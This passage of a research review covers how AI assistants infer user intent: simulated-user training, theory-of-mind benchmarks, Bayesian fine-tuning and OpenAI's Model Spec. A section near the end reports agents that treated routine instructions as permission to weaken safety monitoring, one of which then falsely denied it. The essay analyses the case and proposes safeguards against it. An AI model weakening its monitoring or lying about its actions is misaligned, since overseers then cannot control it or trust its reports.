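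*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), published the same year, has most of these parts. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini play users with a hidden goal, such as a particular article they wanted to produce. To score a reply, they simulated the next few turns of the conversation and measured how well it served the goal and how much the user had to read. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to prefer replies that scored well. The best versions solved 14 per cent of coding problems and 16.5 per cent of mathematics problems, compared with 11 and 12.5 per cent for the same model prompted to ask questions. When 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, those using the trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and spent 10.4 per cent less time than those using models without this training.

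Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained the same small assistant several times, changing only the simulated user. Each time, the judge, but not the assistant, could see the user's intent. Some simulated users were language models prompted to play a part, and others were trained on real users' messages in WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original on tasks from real users.

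| Simulated user during training | Wins against the original assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55% |
| Role-playing model, with a real first message | 60% |
| Role-playing model, with a real first message and a personality | 61% |
| The same, with a newer and larger model | 63% |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 68% |
| The same, with a larger model | 75% |

They then had 283 people compare the assistants in conversation. The assistant trained with the simplest role-player won 51 per cent of the time against the original, no better than chance. The one trained with the learned user model won 58 per cent. Role-playing models simulate unusually cooperative users who write clear, well-organized messages, so an assistant trained with them is poorly prepared for people who skip steps or lose patience. The extra training on real conversations, which the sketch mentions only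 as a possibility, accounted for the improvement. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports the same result from another experiment.

This agrees with the Minecraft comparison, in which a human model learned from people produced a better assistant than one based on an idealized user. It is harder to reconcile with CollabLLM, whose role-played users led to an assistant that people preferred. The difference may be because CollabLLM's reward also covered the user's time and engagement, and its participants all had the same kind of task.

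The gains in the study by Suh and colleagues were largest in creative writing, role play and editing, where success depends on what the user has in mind. They were not significant in mathematics and coding. All the assistants had 3 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how much a far stronger model would gain, since it may already infer what users want well. A language model inferred the users' intents from the recorded conversations, so any mistakes it made became part of the goal that the assistant learned to serve.

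Other groups are extending this kind of training. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) lists several methods that train agents with simulated users, including one for agents that use software tools, and also studies training with users who leave things out. None of these language-model systems has a goal-prediction output like AssistanceZero's. They keep the hidden goal, the simulated person and the shared reward from the assistance game, but the assistant's inferences about the goal stay inside the network. A developer could add a goal-prediction output, for example by training the model to state its probabilities for several readings of a request and scoring them against the hidden task description.

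An assistant can also be trained to help without inferring a goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) proposes rewarding a coding assistant for increasing how much the user's next actions can affect the outcome. Coding assistants often write a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the user has to find and fix. This reward gives the assistant less reason to keep writing past the point where the user's choice matters. In tests with a simulated programmer, the method solved more problems at the first attempt, and human programmers preferred it to a baseline assistant. The method suits assistants that leave important decisions to the user, but an assistant that has to finish a job while the user is away still needs to know what the user wants.

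## How frontier models infer intent without an explicit model

Developers of frontier assistants mostly rely on general training to handle intent, and many also train their models to reason in writing before they answer. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) describes the investment behind language models as a bet that learning patterns in language at sufficient scale could alone produce superhuman AI. Tenenbaum, who helped develop inverse planning, thinks there is far more to intelligence than language. But a designer has little reason to build an explicit model of the user unless it adds something to what these networks already do.

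### Does reasoning help?

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave short psychological tests to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude. Claude is the most informative case because they ran it with reasoning switched on and off. On the standard stories, such as the one about Sally's marble, Claude answered nearly every question correctly in both settings. The researchers also wrote 14 new questions based on small changes to stories that had once confused GPT-3. On these, Claude earned 10 of the 14 points with reasoning and 7 without.

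In one of these stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but it corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the model could already solve such problems and that reasoning makes it do so more reliably. Some problems were too hard for all of the models, such as those where an object had moved but was in plain view. The models still answered that a returning character would look in the old place.

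*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li et al., 2026) ran a much larger test and reached a less favourable conclusion. It compared nine models on Hi-ToM (questions about nested beliefs), ToMATO (questions based on conversations) and ToMBench (questions covering many mental states). Each cell below gives the accuracy without reasoning, then with it. Each Qwen pair is one model with reasoning switched off and on, while each of the other pairs is two different models from one developer.

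| Models | Hi-ToM, all questions | ToMATO, intentions | ToMBench, intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o3 | 0.61, 0.75 | 0.81, 0.80 | 0.85, 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.69, 0.55 | 0.78, 0.76 | 0.84, 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56, 0.48 | 0.74, 0.64 | 0.72, 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.59, 0.68 | 0.74, 0.69 | 0.82, 0.82 |

For questions about intentions, reasoning made almost no difference on ToMBench and lowered accuracy in all four pairs on ToMATO. On Hi-ToM, more reasoning sometimes clearly lowered accuracy. The accuracy of o3 fell from 0.838 at its lowest effort setting to 0.693 at its highest. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.481 to 0.706 when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and made it answer. Gong and colleagues suggest that long reasoning about other minds amplifies noise and overwrites correct first impressions, because the model can't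 check its intermediate steps as it can in mathematics.

A limit on output length may be a simpler explanation for part of this. The researchers limited most models to 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so the limit may have cut many of them off before the model reached a conclusion. Stopping the reasoning early and requiring an answer would then raise the score because the model would at least give one. If the limit also applied to o3, it could explain why more effort lowered its score on Hi-ToM, whose hardest questions need the most steps, and made little difference on the other two benchmarks.

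Unfinished answers can't explain every case in which reasoning lowers accuracy. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from an earlier study in which o3-mini answered questions about characters with true and false beliefs. As its reasoning effort rose from low to high, its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 62.5 to 99.5 per cent, but its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 65.5 to 28.5 per cent, leaving the average at 64 per cent. At high effort, the model apparently expected a false belief in almost every story. An assistant with this tendency would too often treat a user's unusual but deliberate choice as a mistake.

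The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Reasoning helps a model notice a misleading detail in a short story, but it can also make the model see a trick where there is none, and long nested problems give the model more chances to make mistakes. Neither study shows that reasoning helps much with inferring goals. In the reprinted results, o3-mini scored between 38 and 45 per cent on the goal questions in MMToM-QA, where guessing scores 50, and the larger o1 scored between 57 and 60 across its effort settings.

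### Planning what someone will believe

Answering questions about a story is also quite different from what an agent does. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models the opposite task. They told the model what characters should end up believing, and it had to produce those beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. To make Sally think the marble is in the basket when it is in the box, for example, the model has to let her see it in the basket, send her out and then move it to the box.

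Six models attempted 600 of these tasks in settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 per cent and was the only model to outperform the 40 human participants, though its results varied more between settings than theirs did. It was also about as good at producing false beliefs as at answering questions about stories in which someone else had produced them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much worse at producing false beliefs than at answering the questions.

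Inverse planning needs a forward model that predicts what people believe from what they see. GPT-5 evidently has a fairly good one for simple rooms, though nobody programmed it explicitly. The tasks did not require GPT-5 to infer an unknown goal. The newest models named in these studies, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Developers have since released stronger models, so the failures reported here are weak evidence about the models people use now.

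### How a network keeps track of beliefs

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined how two open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B, answer false-belief questions. They copied the output of one small component (an attention head) at a time from one story to another and measured how the answer shifted. In the Qwen model, a group of heads in layers 29 to 35 responds to whether a character's belief still matches the world. Another group, mostly in later layers, then retrieves the object's old or new location.

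Largely the same heads detect a mismatch whether it involves a person's false belief, an outdated photograph, or a copied variable in a Python program that no longer matches the original, so they aren't specific to minds. When the researchers added the signal for an outdated photograph to a story about a person, the model's answer shifted at least as much as it did with the signal for a false belief.

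So these models answer the classic test partly by detecting whether any record, mental or not, is out of date. This is efficient and may be enough for many belief questions. But it doesn't involve weighing one goal against another, and Sahin and colleagues didn't study how models infer desires.

### Bayesian teaching

A developer can also train a network to give the answers that Bayes' rule would give. Researchers at Google and several universities did this with a flight-booking task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025). In each of five rounds, an assistant sees three flights, recommends one and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A user can have a strong or weak preference for high or low values of each feature, or no preference, which gives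 624 kinds of user.

With only 624 possible users, exact inference is feasible. The ideal Bayesian assistant starts by giving each the same probability and, after each round, lowers the probability of those whose preferences don't fit the user's choice. For instance, if the user takes a slow, cheap flight over a fast, expensive one, the assistant lowers the probability of users who care only about speed. After five rounds, it recommends the right flight 81 per cent of the time.

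Language models did much worse. Of the eight the researchers tested, all from 2025 or earlier, the best reached 58 per cent after five rounds, and most hardly improved after the first. Neither prompting them to reason step by step nor giving them 30 rounds helped much. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (Van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) explains that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

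The researchers then trained three small open models on recorded sessions. One version of each learned from an assistant that always knew the right flight, and another learned from the Bayesian assistant, including its wrong guesses. These are the results for Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, where random guessing on flights scores 33 per cent:

| Training | Flights, round 1 | Flights, round 5 | Hotels, round 5 | Web shopping, round 5 |
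|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Correct answers | 50% | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Bayesian assistant itself | 58% | 81% | – | – |

The Bayesian assistant's guesses teach a model better than correct answers do because the guesses depend only on the evidence. Two users who have made identical choices so far may want different flights next, so a model trained on the correct answers sees two conflicting examples with nothing to explain the difference. The Bayesian assistant makes the same recommendation in both cases, so a model trained on its guesses can learn a consistent rule for turning evidence into a recommendation.

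The skill transferred to tasks the models had not trained on. Hotels were an easy test because they have the same structure as flights. Web shopping was harder because it involved real product descriptions and more possible preferences than the researchers could easily list. Gemma gained 19 percentage points on shopping after training on flights, though training directly on shopping worked better. When flights had up to eight features, the trained models fell only moderately further behind exact inference, even though eight features with five levels of preference each allow about 390,000 kinds of user.

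In a test with people, five hundred participants stated their preferences and then chose flights. The models that had learned from the Bayesian assistant improved from round to round and did better than those trained on correct answers. But the untrained models did well from the start without learning anything about the individual, because most people have predictable tastes, such as a preference for cheaper flights. In some model families, the untrained models did about as well as the trained ones.

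The trained models also did better with people than the Bayesian assistant used to train them. The assistant's human model assumed that people's choices would match their stated preferences, which they didn't always do, and the trained models were less sensitive to this misspecification. An engineer could probably narrow the gap by giving the assistant a prior based on real travellers and a Boltzmann rule that allows for inconsistent choices. This is easy for flights, where the hypotheses fit in a short table, but much harder for web shopping.

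### Finding the posterior inside the network

A model may recommend the right flight without representing anything like a posterior. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the same Gemma models to see whether they represent one. The version trained on Bayesian guesses made the same recommendation as the ideal assistant 84 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the version trained on correct answers. When the Bayesian-trained version differed from the ideal assistant, it usually leaned towards the assistant's second choice.

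They then trained probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. From about layer 15 of 42, the probes could partly recover the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the user's preferences. To test whether the models use this information, they altered the activity to represent a particular preference, such as a dislike of high prices. They scored how often each model changed its recommendation when Bayes' rule required it and kept it otherwise. The model trained on Bayesian guesses scored 0.77. The one trained on correct answers scored 0.52, close to chance, so its recommendations seem to depend little on the beliefs the probes found.

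The last experiment put the beliefs the probes recovered into the ideal assistant's own formula for choosing a flight. This raised agreement with the ideal assistant only from 0.84 to 0.86 for the model trained on Bayesian guesses, but from 0.69 to 0.78 for the other model. The first model was therefore already making good use of the beliefs it had inferred, and most of its remaining errors came from inaccuracies in those beliefs.

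These experiments weaken one of the main objections to learned systems, that an engineer cannot open the network and change the prior. The researchers did something close to that, but they had to alter eight layers and more than 30 tokens at once because the belief isn't stored in any single place. They also needed the exact Bayesian answers to train the probes, and a developer who wanted to read a coding agent's beliefs about its user this way wouldn't have those answers.

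### Training on beliefs and desires

Another way to make a network's inferences readable is to give it separate outputs for mental states and train each one on the true values. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 destinations. Each pedestrian has stable preferences and may wrongly believe that some destinations are closed. The network receives the start of the current walk and a sample of earlier walks, including recent ones. If someone used to visit a cafe regularly but hasn't been there lately, that suggests they think it is closed.

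The network predicts the person's preferences and the probability that the person thinks each place is open. It must then predict the destination from these two outputs and the current walk, without using the earlier walks. An engineer can therefore change a predicted belief and see how the predicted destination changes. Changing the belief so that the person thinks a place is closed made the network less likely to predict that place, though the researchers describe the effect as complex. Changing the preferences shifted the predictions towards places that suited them.

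The network outperformed others that had no training on mental states and did about as well as one that had the training but not the restriction, so making the representation editable reduced accuracy only slightly. A Bayesian planner built with knowledge of how the simulated people walked served as an approximate upper limit. A real designer would not have that knowledge. They would also lack the training labels, because nobody records what pedestrians believe about opening hours. The categories of desire and the list of places are also fixed in advance, so the method replaces the calculations of older inverse planners but keeps their closed hypothesis space.

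### What developers publish

The public evidence about how deployed assistants infer intent is mostly policies. OpenAI's Model Spec describes model behaviour in words rather than mathematics, although *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a formal framework. OpenAI revised it on October 29, 2026, and explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions, so that they can use judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

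The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the part on faithfulness also covers who may instruct the model. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. A new passage explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want.

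An inverse planner would use the same evidence, but the guidance leaves the model to judge how to weigh it. Whether the guidance is enough for hard cases is disputed. In the commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, finds the new version similar in substance to the old one and objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the answer is unclear. A policy also shows only how a developer wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they do behave. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, says that by OpenAI's own account its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version, and that the company is exploring new training methods.

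### Agents that weakened their monitoring

Nine days before it published the new Spec, OpenAI described two failures involving this kind of judgement. ABC News reported in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be a harmless form of excessive persistence, but had not found a satisfying explanation.

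An explicit posterior might have prevented this. Suppose an operator tells an agent to remove whatever is slowing a job down, and the agent considers whether that includes the monitoring software. The prior probability that the operator would allow this is 1 per cent. Operators who would allow it give this instruction 60 per cent of the time, and others give it 20 per cent of the time. The posterior probability is then 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.198), or about 3 per cent. An agent that acted on this number would leave the monitoring software alone or ask.

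The calculation works only because the example includes the right question. A designer might instead have listed goals such as making the job faster, reducing its cost and fixing an error. The agent could then be 99 per cent sure that the operator wanted a faster job, and be correct, but still switch off the monitoring to speed it up. None of the listed goals includes keeping the monitoring running, which operators rarely ask for because they take it for granted.

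In a hybrid system, a language model would supply the likelihoods, and a model that mistakes a routine instruction for permission to weaken the monitoring might well give that wrong reading a high probability. If asking takes one minute and wrongly weakening the monitoring does as much damage as losing 10,000 minutes of work, the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.99 per cent sure. No test of a hybrid system described so far shows calibration near that level. A fixed rule that agents may never change their own monitoring without approval would be simpler and safer than relying on inference.

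It is also unclear whether the agents misunderstood anything. The false denial is consistent with an agent having some indication that its action was unwelcome. If an agent already represents what the operator wants and acts against it, a more accurate posterior won't change its behaviour.

An explicit posterior could still have helped the investigation. If the system had recorded its probabilities before acting, and those probabilities had determined the action, engineers could have checked whether the agent was sure it had permission or had never considered the question, which are faults that need different repairs. But if a network chooses actions separately, as in AssistanceZero with its search switched off, engineers might not be able to tell from the record why the agent acted.

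### What frequent updates would cost

Developers might also leave out the posterior because of the computation it requires. Suppose an agent works for 200 steps and considers 20 hypotheses about what its user wants. If a language model estimates one likelihood per call, as in LAIP-style systems, updating every hypothesis at every step takes 4,000 calls. At one second each, the calls would take about 67 minutes in sequence, or a little over three minutes if the 20 calls at each step ran in parallel.

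The amount of computation also depends on how much text each call processes. If each step adds 500 tokens to the record and every call processes the whole record so far, the 4,000 calls process about 200 million tokens in total, compared with 10 million for an agent that makes one call per step. Reusing the computation for text that the calls share would reduce the difference but not remove it.

Most of these updates are unnecessary, because an agent's own actions provide little evidence about what its user wants. New evidence arrives mainly when the user writes something, corrects the agent or changes a file. If that happens 8 times in 200 steps, updating all 20 hypotheses each time takes 160 calls instead of 4,000. A system could also drop unlikely hypotheses. Updating at every step, but keeping only the four most likely hypotheses after the first 20 steps, takes 1,120 calls. However, the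 agent could not recover if the user's real goal was among the 16 it dropped.

Another option is to calculate a posterior only before actions that are hard to undo. With five such actions in a session, this takes 100 calls, each scoring everything the user has said and done so far. The agent would make reversible mistakes in between, which the user could correct. A single call that judges a long record may be less accurate than many calls that each judge one step, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

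The agent also has to recognize which actions are hard to undo. If it judges this itself, it may skip the check in just the cases where it has misread its instructions, as the agents in the October incidents may have done. Ordinary code could instead pause the agent whenever a command would delete data, send a message, spend money, or change permissions or monitoring.
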